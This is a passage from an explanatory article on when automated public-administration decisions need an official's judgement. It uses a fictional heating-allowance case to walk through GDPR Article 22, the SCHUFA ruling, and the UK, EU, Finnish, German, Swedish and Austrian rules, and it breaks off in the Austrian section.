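# Human Escalation and Suspension Points in Automated Government Decisions

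## How an automated official decision is made and where a person may be needed

An automated decision in public administration takes effect without a person reviewing and approving it individually. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act defines it in almost the same way, according to *Instructions and support* on Työmarkkinatori, the state's employment-services site. Authorities use such decisions mainly where they handle many similar cases. German authorities send out broadcasting-fee notices and register motor vehicles this way, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026), and German tax offices may assess tax fully automatically. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, automatically awards student aid when the award matches the application, and cancels benefits when a register shows that the recipient has died. In February 2026, only about a fifth of Kela's decision-making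 was automatic. The agency was then buying an American system for almost 600 million euros that should automate roughly 80 percent of decisions, according to *Clear News* (Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, 2026).

Some decisions cannot be made this way because they depend on a judgement that the law reserves for an official, a person with legal authority to decide the case for the public body. Software that handles such cases needs an escalation point, a place in the process where a case or a question must pass to an official. It also needs a trigger, the condition that sends the case there. The software must then wait, and someone must be able to find out later how long it waited and why.

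### One application for a heating allowance

For example, a fictional town pays a heating allowance of 400 euros each winter. The population register must show that the applicant lives in the town on 1 November. The household's income in the last tax assessment must be below 24,000 euros, and nobody in the household may have already received the allowance that winter. The town may also pay all or part of the allowance to people above the income limit if refusal would cause special hardship.

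Ms Lind applies online on 3 November. The portal records the time, gives the application a number and checks that she has filled in the required fields. A program then collects the facts. It reads her address from the population register, her household's income from the tax register and any earlier payments from the town's ledger. Next it compares these facts with the conditions. She lives in the town and has had no payment this winter, but her household's income was 25,100 euros, which is 1,100 over the limit.

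Her neighbour, with 19,000 euros, passes every check. The program calculates his 400 euros, produces the letter and orders the payment, and no one at the town hall learns that he applied.

Lind has also written in the free-text box that her husband died in September, that last year's figure includes his wages, and that she now lives on a part-time salary in a house with electric heating. None of this changes the comparisons. A program that only made those comparisons would refuse her without anyone applying the hardship clause. German lawmakers guarded against a similar problem when they allowed fully automatic decisions in 2017. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, the lawmakers added a sentence to the general procedure act requiring an authority that uses automatic devices to take account of relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss.

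The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, advises them to map whether the path to a decision involves judgement or discretion, and to take legal advice before automating it. The town's map shows one point that involves judgement or discretion, directly after a failed income check. If the town has put an escalation point there, the program stops and the case appears in the work list of an official, Mr Berg. He reads Lind's lines, asks her for a recent payslip, concludes that a refusal would cause special hardship, and settles on 300 euros. He enters both conclusions with his reasons. The program then resumes, writes the letter and orders the payment.

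If nobody checks that letter before it goes out, the decision still counts as automated under the Finnish definition. According to Työmarkkinatori, an authority in Finland may resolve a matter automatically even when part of it needs case-by-case consideration, provided that an official has already reviewed the facts that call for it. The label "automated" therefore refers to the last step, and a person may have settled the hardest question earlier.

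### Discretion and margin of assessment

Berg made two legally different judgements. He first judged whether a death in the family and a much lower income amounted to "special hardship". The room to judge whether a vague legal condition is met is called a margin of assessment. Once he had found hardship, the word "may" allowed him to choose 400 euros, 300 euros or some other part of the sum. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful outcomes.

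Countries differ in whether they separate discretion from judgement, as ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, has noted. German law has a term for each, "Ermessen" (discretion) and "Beurteilungsspielraum" (margin of assessment), and its provision on fully automatic decisions, which Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, excludes cases involving either. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman uses "discretion" for both, including provisions with the word "may" and standards such as "fit and proper person". The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) for agencies from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, gives further examples of judgement, such as whether to begin an investigation or whether a person has made reasonable efforts.

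The town's software therefore needs to give Berg two fields, one for each judgement. A single "approve" button would record that Lind gets money, but not whether Berg thought her situation a clear case of hardship and chose a reduced sum, or thought it a doubtful case and split the difference, which would be a mistake in law.

### What different programs can do with the clause

A fixed-rule program applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, a case continues if income is below 24,000 and otherwise goes to the escalation point. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) point out in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* that such a program always gives the same output for the same input, but doesn't consider the particulars of a case. The town could write a crude hardship rule, such as "income has fallen by 40 percent since the last assessment",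 but that would replace the clause with another income test.

A statistical model derives its rule from past cases. The town would train it on thousands of old hardship applications and the officials' decisions, to find which features tended to go with approval. For Lind, the model might return 0.62. This is an estimate of how often officials accepted people whose data resembled hers, not a finding about her. If officials used to be too strict, the model will reproduce their strictness. Changes in the law can also cause problems. Mitrou and colleagues describe a pilot in which a public body tested an AI tool on housing-benefit applications and abandoned it because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate income in advance. Kela does not use machine-learned or statistical rules in its automated decisions and automates only what it considers indisputable.

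A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on large amounts of text reads documents, chooses the next step and uses other software to carry it out. It could read Lind's three lines, notice that the tax figure includes a dead man's wages, request the payslip and draft a reasoned finding of hardship. Software used to be unable to interpret free text, but that obstacle has largely gone. It is harder to establish whether the finding is any good, because no register contains the right answer. *Street-Level AI* (2025) gave several language models pairs of household profiles and compared their choices with official scoring systems and with caseworkers' decisions. Given the profiles alone, the models were inconsistent. Each became fairly consistent with itself once the researchers added an explicit risk estimate from a conventional statistical model, but the models still differed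 from one another in whom they favoured.

Those models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But the town's rules give the judgement to the authority, and even a consistent model has no legal power to exercise it unless a law confers that power. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) argues that any language-model tool supporting such decisions should be built around the official's expertise and value judgements.

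Software can also take part without deciding anything. OPC lists systems that recommend a decision, comment on the law, prepare a summary or match data. Worcestershire County Council in England uses AI to help process bus pass applications, 2,500 of them according to Lepone (2026) in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*. Such support can still influence the outcome. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the British Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers gave more scrutiny to applicants with a higher score. When two organisations challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. This reply did not address how far the tool had influenced the officers' decisions.

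### Required approval and power to override

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose asking what happens if the person does nothing, which is a more exact test than whether a person is present somewhere in the process. In one arrangement, no decision can be issued unless the person acts. In the other, the decision is issued by default, but the person can prevent or change it. Engineers call the first a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop", though they often use these terms loosely. In administrative terms, the first is required approval and the second is a power to override.

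Baum and Laux take as their example two adjacent levels of a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At the first level, the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves". At the second, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale, the second level gives the computer one step more authority, but Baum and Laux argue that it gives the person a different kind of role.

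If Berg's approval is required, the program drafts a refusal for Lind and holds it until he signs. If he only has a power to override, the program shows him the same draft and sends it after five working days unless he stops it. Lind gets her 300 euros under either arrangement if Berg reads the file promptly and corrects the draft. But if he is ill for two weeks, she has no decision and no money under required approval, while under the power to override she gets a refusal that nobody read before it was sent.

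A compulsory signature counts as required approval even when the official signs by routine, because the decision could not be issued without it. An official who watches a program and chooses not to step in does not help cause the decision, however attentive he is. A delay alone does not change this. If the town holds back each day's letters so that Berg can pull some out, he can still change Lind's decision before it takes effect, but if he reads a sample at the end of the month, he can only change how the program treats later applicants.

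Kela has an arrangement close to the veto window, except that the recipient holds the veto. It may automatically issue a proposed decision on student aid, which becomes final unless the recipient requests a review. The protection depends on the student reading the letter and noticing the error in time.

Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person's approval is not, as a general rule, safer than giving a person the power to override. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and its wording might suggest that a perfunctory click is enough to avoid the restriction. But a person who must approve every case and clicks through them all, perhaps out of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough), protects nobody. A well-prepared person with the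 power to override may do better. Both positions require meaningful human involvement, which means the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Baum and Laux's argument is sound as far as it goes, but for benefits much depends on the default. Berg's inattention costs the town money if its program pays unless he objects, but it costs Lind money if the program refuses unless he objects.

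### Handing over, suspending and reviewing

People often use the phrase "goes to a human" for different operations. One is a handover, which moves a case, or one question in it, from the program to an official. The Finnish immigration service (Migri) hands incomplete or unclear applications to a specialist, according to its *Automated decision*. The official may then finish the case without further use of the program.

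A process is suspended when it cannot continue until an official acts. When the program stopped at Lind's failed income check, it kept her data and its place in the sequence, and it resumed from there once Berg had answered. The waiting period runs from the suspension until the process resumes or the case is closed. A case can also be handed to an official without suspending the process. In the veto-window version, Berg receives the file, but the process continues and the refusal goes out on the fifth working day whether or not he has opened it, so a town using this version cannot assure applicants that "an official will look at your case."

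If review comes only after the decision has issued, Lind already holds a refusal and has to act herself, usually within a deadline for appeal. The official can still correct the decision, and as Palmiotto notes, the GDPR provides for a right to human intervention where it permits fully automated decisions. But in the meantime the refusal stands and the house is cold. Where the law gives the judgement itself to an official, a right to human review afterwards is therefore no substitute for stopping the process before a decision is made.

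### What sends a case to an official

Four kinds of trigger can bring a case to an escalation point. The first is a legal rule that reserves a judgement for a person, as Finnish law does for matters that need case-by-case consideration. The second is a routing rule, which is a condition that the authority writes into its own process. Maanmittauslaitos' *Automated decision-making* describes how the Finnish land survey passes a matter to an application officer if more information is needed or the decision would be negative. The third is uncertainty in a model's answer. Passing a case to a person for this reason is called deferral, and the town might arrange it for any hardship estimate between 0.3 and 0.7. The fourth is a request by the person affected. German taxpayers can make one in a special section of the tax return, though this helps only those who know that they have something to explain.

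## When data-protection law requires a person in the decision

Ms Lind's neighbour got his 400 euros after a program compared a few facts with the town's conditions. His case required no judgement, but Article 22 of the GDPR, an EU law, still restricts the town from deciding it without a person. The article applies because of how an authority reaches a decision, whether or not the decision involves discretion. Its first paragraph protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or finances.

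Although Article 22(1) of the GDPR uses the word "right", the EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never complains. Lawyers usually call the judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

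The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU interpreted the word broadly. The court relied partly on recital 71, an explanatory paragraph preceding the articles, under which a decision "may include a measure". A public body can therefore make a decision before it issues the formal notice at the end of a procedure. For example, automatically stopping someone's payments while an official investigates suspected fraud may already count as one.

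The condition about effects is easy to meet in public administration. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, and a tax assessment changes a person's legal position just as directly. On its wording, Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, such as the award of a benefit, because it does not require the legal effect to be adverse. The parallel rule in Article 11 of the EU's directive on police data (*CHAPTER II Principles*, 2020) refers to "an adverse legal effect". The alternative of a "similarly significant" effect matters mainly for steps that do not themselves change anyone's legal position, such as a score or a risk flag.

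Most disputes concern the word "solely". Using fixed rules instead of a statistical model does not exempt the town, because the phrase "including profiling" implies that other automated processing also counts. A decision falls outside Article 22 only if a person contributes something real to the individual case. Rijo reports that 2017 guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities require more than "a token review". Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, writes in his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the person must have the power to review the machine's result on its merits and change it, and must use that power. Programming the software or helping to train it does not count.

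By that standard Lind's award was not solely automated, because Mr Berg decided both the question of hardship and the amount. The decision would still count as automated under Finnish law. The test of meaningful human involvement distinguishes a contribution like his from a routine click. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Why public bodies need an authorising law

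Article 22 lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision.

Public bodies can rarely rely on a contract. The town, for example, has no contract with Lind over her heating allowance. Consent is hardly better, because people must be free to refuse it. Under recital 43 of the GDPR, organisations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly where one of them is a public authority. Someone who needs 400 euros to heat a house in winter will consent to whatever the application asks. That leaves authorisation by law, which suits public bodies because the GDPR already requires a basis in law when they process personal data for a public task.

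The authorising law must itself contain safeguards, but Article 22 describes these only as "suitable measures". Its third paragraph sets a specific minimum only for decisions based on contract or consent, where the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A government could read this difference as permission to automate refusals without giving anyone access to an official. The police directive does not have this gap, since it expressly requires the authorising law to provide at least a right to human intervention.

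The SCHUFA judgment closed the gap for the GDPR. Drawing on recital 71, the CJEU held that an authorising law must give people at least the same three rights as they have under a contract or consent. The law must also oblige the authority to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, keep the risk of error low, correct inaccurate data, secure the data, and prevent discriminatory effects. The court wrote "must" where the recital has only "should". These requirements are guidance to the German court and are not part of the formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which concerns scores, but a national court would need a good reason to depart from them.

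The judges added that even under a law with all these safeguards, the processing must comply with the GDPR's general principles, including the requirement that personal data be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The income figure that put Lind over the limit was correct for last year but no longer matches her household's income. A law that let the town refuse her based on that figure, with no way to correct it before or after the decision, would be hard to defend even if every refusal letter mentioned a right to human intervention.

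Stricter conditions apply to special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin and religious belief. An automated decision may rely on such data only with explicit consent, or if a law permits its use for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. These conditions complicate hardship clauses, because people explain hardship by describing illnesses. A fixed-rule program that ignores the free-text box does not base its decision on these descriptions, but a language-model agent that reads the box and makes the decision itself may well do so. The town would then need a legal basis that covers health data.

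### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to OQ, as the judgment calls her, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that predicts how likely people are to pay their debts. SCHUFA places each person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. OQ asked the company to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

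OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The judges answered that a credit score could itself be an automated decision. They considered the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the effects, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is insufficient. A score with that much influence significantly affects the person, regardless of who signs the refusal.

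The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The score would then be a preparatory step, outside Article 22. OQ could not demand an explanation of it from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally would not have the information to give one. The judges thought this would allow Article 22 to be circumvented and leave a gap in legal protection.

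They therefore ruled that the automated calculation of a person's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with that person. They left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised such scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but did not mention their calculation.

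A commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the judges took the crucial point from the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave. The judges did not define "strongly" or set a percentage. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on evidence of what its recipients do with it, which the organisation that calculates the score may not have.

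### When the official comes after the score

Suppose a regional data office calculates hardship scores and sends them to the town, where Berg signs every decision. If he approves nearly everyone above 0.5 and refuses nearly everyone below, Lind's score of 0.62 in effect decides her case. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score then counts as the decision under Article 22, even though Berg signs afterwards. The regional office would need a law that authorises the scoring and provides safeguards at that stage. Lind could ask the office for an explanation.

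The ruling does not strictly extend this far, because it concerns a credit agency, a third party and a contract, but two public bodies that divide the work in the same way are a close parallel. If the town calculates the score itself, the parallel is weaker, since one organisation holds all the information and the gap that worried the judges disappears. The town would still have to show that its decisions are not "solely" automated, and an official who nearly always adopts the score is weak evidence of that. Helbing's view that mere decision support falls outside Article 22 likewise holds only as long as the person does not rely too heavily on the support.

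The town should therefore find out how far Berg depends on the score. How often he agrees with it is a poor measure, because his decisions and the score may reflect the same facts. A better test would be to give him a sample of cases without the score and compare his answers with those he gives when he sees it. The town could also have Berg read the file and record his finding on hardship before he sees the score. That takes more of his time than checking a recommendation, and the town may find that having the score no longer saves much.

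### What the authority must be able to explain

People can hardly contest a decision without knowing how it was made. The CJEU dealt with this in a second credit case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), which most lawyers call Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of insufficient credit standing. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision.

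The right to an explanation is in Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the judgment, as quoted by the blog datenschutz notizen, the organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but the judges thought that telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome could help. An organisation that claims a trade secret cannot simply refuse to answer and must, as Rijo explains, put the claim before the competent authority or court. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

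For a fixed-rule program, the explanation fits in a few lines. A letter to Lind could state that the program took an income of 25,100 euros from her household's last tax assessment, that the limit is 24,000, that an income 1,101 euros lower would have led to payment, and that nobody has examined hardship. She would see at once that the income figure is out of date. To explain a statistical model's result, the town would have to keep the data and the version of the model it used that day. A language model can write fluent reasons for any refusal, but they may not describe how the result came about, and the judgment requires an explanation of what the organisation actually did.

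### A person before the decision or on request

Under Article 22, an official must take part before a decision takes effect unless an exception applies. If one does, the decision may be issued without anyone having seen it, and the person affected can then ask for an official to intervene. Thomas Helbing points out that a real review beforehand makes this later right redundant, because the human intervention has already taken place. Any ordinary right of appeal remains.

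The Dutch data-protection authority insisted on human review before decisions take effect in a case against Uber. The company's software had automatically blocked drivers' accounts, sometimes permanently, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed against the fine, and the courts have not yet ruled.

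Suppose instead that a law authorises the town to refuse Lind automatically, and that she then asks for human intervention. The town must give the case to someone who can consider her account and change the result. Article 12 of the GDPR gives an organisation one month to tell a person what action it has taken on a request under Article 22, and up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If Lind's right comes from the authorising law, that law should settle the details, including who may review the refusal and by when. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be new to the case.

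Neither Article 22 nor recital 71 suspends a contested decision, so the refusal stays in force while Lind waits, unless national law provides otherwise. Suspension would help someone whom the town has ordered to repay an allowance, because it would delay the payment. But suspending Lind's refusal would still leave her without money, so she needs a quick new decision or a provisional payment. Uber's drivers were in a similar position, because they lost their income from the platform while their accounts were blocked.

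Article 22 does not pause the deadline for an ordinary appeal either. If Lind asks for human intervention and waits a month for the answer before appealing, she may be too late. A legislature can prevent this by treating the request as an appeal, or by starting the appeal period only when the official has answered. At the least, the refusal letter should explain that she may have to both request human intervention and appeal.

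### Does a right on request burden the wrong people?

Critics of a right to human review on request object that it helps those who least need help. To use it, a person must open the letter, realise that a program made the decision, suspect a mistake and write a request, often within weeks. People who are ill, recently bereaved, in debt or unable to read the language well are less likely to manage this, and hardship clauses exist for these same people.

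The leading cases are consistent with this objection but cannot prove it. OQ needed more than five years, a lawyer and two courts to learn that Article 22 could apply to her score. The Uber case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The drivers had the support of a human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which submitted the complaints to the French regulator. That regulator was not the competent one because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority took over. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, and the fine came in August 2026. People who never complained do not appear in such cases, so the cases do not show how many there are.

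Because Article 22 is a prohibition, a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a complaint, and an organisation that automates unlawfully cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody objected. This helps drivers whose accounts Uber blocked without a valid exception, but it does little for Lind. Once a law authorises the town's program, the regulator has no breach to punish, and Lind relies largely on a right that she has to invoke herself.

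A right to human involvement on request is only the minimum. The CJEU listed what an authorising law must include, and a legislature can add to the list. It can require the authority to tell people plainly that no official has looked at their case, or to accept requests by telephone. Finland gives people a free review by an official. Authorities can also send every prospective refusal to an official, as the Finnish land survey does.

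Defenders of automation can also argue that if an official had to approve every case, most applicants would wait longer for a decision that was never in doubt, and officials with hundreds of files a day would end up approving them with little scrutiny. That is a fair argument against requiring a person in every case, but it does not show that a right to human review on request is enough for refusals. Where the applicant has little money and the law contains a hardship clause, such a right seems to me insufficient, and an official should review the case before it is refused.

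### The United Kingdom's rule since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Rijo describes this as the opposite of the EU's default, because organisations may now make significant decisions automatically as long as they provide safeguards, except where special categories of data are involved.

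Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The EU's Article 22 has no such wording, so the EU test comes from guidelines and courts. Under Article 22B, significant decisions based on special categories of data still require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

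Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decisions it has taken about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to make regulations on several of these points, including what counts as meaningful human involvement. Ministers can therefore change this definition without a new act of Parliament, whereas changing the text of the EU's rule takes a full legislative procedure.

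If Lind lived in England, this part of data-protection law would let her council refuse her automatically even if no law specifically authorised automated refusals, provided that it gave her the safeguards in Article 22C. The council would still need a lawful basis for using her data and the legal power to make the decision. In the EU, the town would need both the authorising law and the safeguards, so a legislature would at least have had to consider automated refusals beforehand.

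The difference between the UK and EU rules is smaller for benefits that depend on health. Decisions about a disability allowance can hardly avoid using health data, so the UK restriction applies to them much as the EU's does. The difference is greatest for decisions based on income, residence or vehicle registration, which a British authority can now assume by default that it may automate. The objection about burdens is also stronger for these decisions, because the law requires an official's involvement only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. The duty to inform people about the decision helps only if they read and understand what they receive.

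### The EU's proposed change

The European Commission wants to rewrite the EU's rule as well. Its proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law dated 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Article 22, which now begins with a right, would instead provide that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may be solely automated only under one of the three existing exceptions. It would also make clear that a solely automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

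*EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Arendt, calls the change a clarification. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, calls it a weakening of a key safeguard. Both descriptions have some merit. The word "only" would preserve the prohibition, but companies would no longer have to explain why a person could not decide on a loan or a phone contract. The change would affect public bodies less, since they depend on authorising laws and the proposal leaves that exception in place.

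It is uncertain whether the change will survive. The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, circulated its first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that this text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) lists Article 22 among the points agreed, which is consistent with the Council having dropped the change but does not confirm it.

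Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after that, and the Commission's wording could return in those talks. Until the new law takes effect, an authority in the EU that wants to decide without a person still needs one of the exceptions in the current Article 22.

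## Discretion: which judgments administrative law keeps for officials

Finland, Germany and Sweden each have a general rule on automated decisions in their administrative procedure law, and Austria's parliament approved one in the autumn of 2026. Such a rule can serve as the authorising law required by Article 22 of the GDPR. It can also settle whether a program may decide cases that call for judgement, which data-protection law leaves open. Germany excludes these cases from automation, while Finland allows a program to finish them once a person has made the judgement. Sweden's rule does not mention judgement, and according to the notes to Austria's first draft, discretion is not an obstacle in itself.

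### Finland: a person judges and the program finishes

Finnish authorities had used software in their casework for decades, but no statute provided for automated administrative decisions, according to the government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande*, the 2022 bill that led to the present law. The government had already tried to authorise such decisions in separate bills on immigration, patient insurance and social insurance. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected that these bills did not define precisely enough which decisions a program could make. It also thought the immigration bills raised problems of good administration and of officials' legal responsibility for their decisions. In 2019 the committee told the government to examine the general law instead and to hold back further bills for single fields.

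Sections 53e to 53g of the Administrative Procedure Act contain the general rules, which have applied since May 2023. Under section 53e, as translated in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official or another person handling the matter has already assessed the parts that do.

If the town with the heating allowance were in Finland, Ms Lind's neighbour would come under the simple version of the rule, because his case consists of three comparisons with register data. Lind's case needs the mixed version, which would run like this:

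1. The program checks her address, her earlier payments and her household's income. None of this needs judgement.
2. The income is over the limit, so the outcome now depends on the hardship clause. The program stops.
3. Mr Berg assesses whether a refusal would cause special hardship and how much the town should pay. He records "yes" and "300 euros", with his reasons.
4. The program treats his answers as fixed values, like the address from the population register. Nothing is left that needs case-by-case consideration.
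5. The program puts the decision together and issues it without showing the final text to anyone.

The law requires a person to assess every part of the decision that needs assessing. This can be more demanding than having Berg approve the decision as a whole, which the law does not require. Suppose Lind's adult son sleeps at her house on weekdays, and it is unclear whether he belongs to her household. If Berg answers only the question of hardship, the program is not allowed to finish the case, even though an official has looked at it. A careful town would have the program list the open questions in each case and issue no decision until a person has answered all of them.

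An assessment can also go out of date. If the tax register changes after Berg has found hardship but before the decision goes out, his finding rests on an old figure. Section 53e does not expressly cover this, but the town could hardly claim that an official had assessed facts he never saw. The program should therefore send the case back to him.

Whatever the program does by itself must follow processing rules that the authority considered and drew up beforehand. This requirement suits a fixed-rule program but is difficult to reconcile with a statistical model or a language-model agent, because no one at the authority drew up the rule that produces the result. Berg may still read a summary that a language model has written for him, since the requirement applies to the automatic part of the process and not to his assessment. The 2022 bill also addressed who bears official responsibility for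 automated decisions, the point that had troubled the committee.

### Finland's right to free review

Under section 53f, an authority may decide automatically only if the recipient can demand a correction of the decision "in all respects" and free of charge. The authority that made the decision, or another belonging to the same data controller, handles the demand. Section 53e bars the automatic resolution of such demands, so a person has to consider the case at this stage, even if no one did before.

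Under the usual procedure for these demands, the recipient has 30 days from notification to write to the authority, stating which decision is wrong, what should change and why. The authority must treat the request as urgent and can amend the decision, annul it or reject the request. It must give reasons, even when an ordinary decision could go without them. Because the review covers all aspects of the decision, Lind could argue not only that the program had misread a register, but also that Berg should have settled on 400 euros instead of 300.

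The one exception to this condition is that the authority need not offer free correction if the automatic decision approves a person's claim and the claim does not concern anyone else. The neighbour, who asked for 400 euros and got it, has nothing to correct. If Lind had applied for the full sum, the exception would not cover her, because she got only part of it. The guarantee also protects only natural persons, so a small company that receives an automated refusal has to rely on any other remedies the law provides.

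Section 53g also requires the decision to state that the authority resolved the matter automatically and to refer to the published decision by which the authority introduced the automation. If a matter ends without a formal written decision, the authority must give the same information in another way by the time the case closes, together with the data on which the result is based.

### Germany: no automation where judgement is required

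Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act sets two conditions for a fully automatic decision. A legal provision must permit it, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A German town would therefore need a separate provision allowing fully automatic decisions, for example in the rules on the heating allowance. Even with that provision, Lind's case would fall outside section 35a because it would not meet the second condition.

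The hardship clause's effect on other applicants is less obvious. The town must pay anyone who meets the three conditions, so the neighbour's award involves no judgement and, on the wording of section 35a, a program can issue it. But if an applicant is over the income limit, the town may still pay on grounds of hardship, and it has to assess whether hardship exists. The better reading is that the program may pay automatically but may not refuse automatically on grounds of income, even if the applicant has not mentioned any difficulty.

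Section 24 of the act requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the automatic procedure would miss. This duty covers the death of Lind's husband but not her opinion that the limit is too low, which is an argument rather than a fact. The section does not specify how the authority should meet the duty, but a form with nowhere to report a change in circumstances would make doing so almost impossible.

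German and Finnish law differ less in practice than their wording suggests. In both countries Berg must judge the hardship, and a program may do the rest. But if he enters his two answers and the program issues the letter, a German lawyer would normally say that an official took part, so the decision was not fully automatic and section 35a does not apply. Finnish law classifies the same decision as automated and requires the notice and the free review. In Finland Lind would learn that nobody had read the final text, which she might not learn in Germany.

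A proposal before the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament, would have added a sentence to the state's procedure act permitting fully automatic procedures and the use of artificial intelligence, subject to other rules. An authority would then have to check whether any rule prohibited automation, rather than find one that permitted it. The effect on cases like Lind's would depend on whether those other rules still barred automating judgement.

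### Sweden: a permission without a limit

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 allows one official to make a decision alone, several to make it jointly, or the authority to make it automatically. It does not require a further law for each field or distinguish between decisions that need judgement and those that do not.

A Swedish authority must still apply a hardship clause, and a program that only compares Lind's income with the limit has applied the law wrongly. The error, however, is in the content of the decision rather than in how the authority made it. A German court could set aside an automatic refusal because the authority had no power to issue it automatically. A Swedish court would have to find that the result was wrong or that the authority had not investigated the case properly, and it could do so only if Lind appealed.

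Section 28 also contains no safeguards of its own. The rights that the SCHUFA judgment requires of an authorising law must come from Sweden's general rules on hearing, correction and appeal, or from the legislation for each field. The Swedish approach usefully lets an authority automate part of a discretionary field without first settling whether a particular phrase confers a margin of assessment. But the authority itself decides where a case must stop, and the general act gives outsiders few criteria for judging that choice.

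### Austria: from human approval to automated decisions

Austrian law used to impose the strictest form of required approval. Under section 18(3) of the General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG), an office-holder, which lawyers take to mean a human being, had to approve each written decision, even when a machine produced decisions in large numbers. A decision without this approval had no legal effect, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a draft amendment of March 2026.

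The Austrian constitution requires less. In 1987 the Constitutional Court held that what were then called "computer decisions" are valid only if an authority actually caused them and can exert a "determining influence" on the automated process. They need no signature or link to a particular person's thinking. The court had explained in 1980 that a printout can express an authority's will if the competent official approves it, or if the authority approves the program and the program leaves its operators no room to decide.

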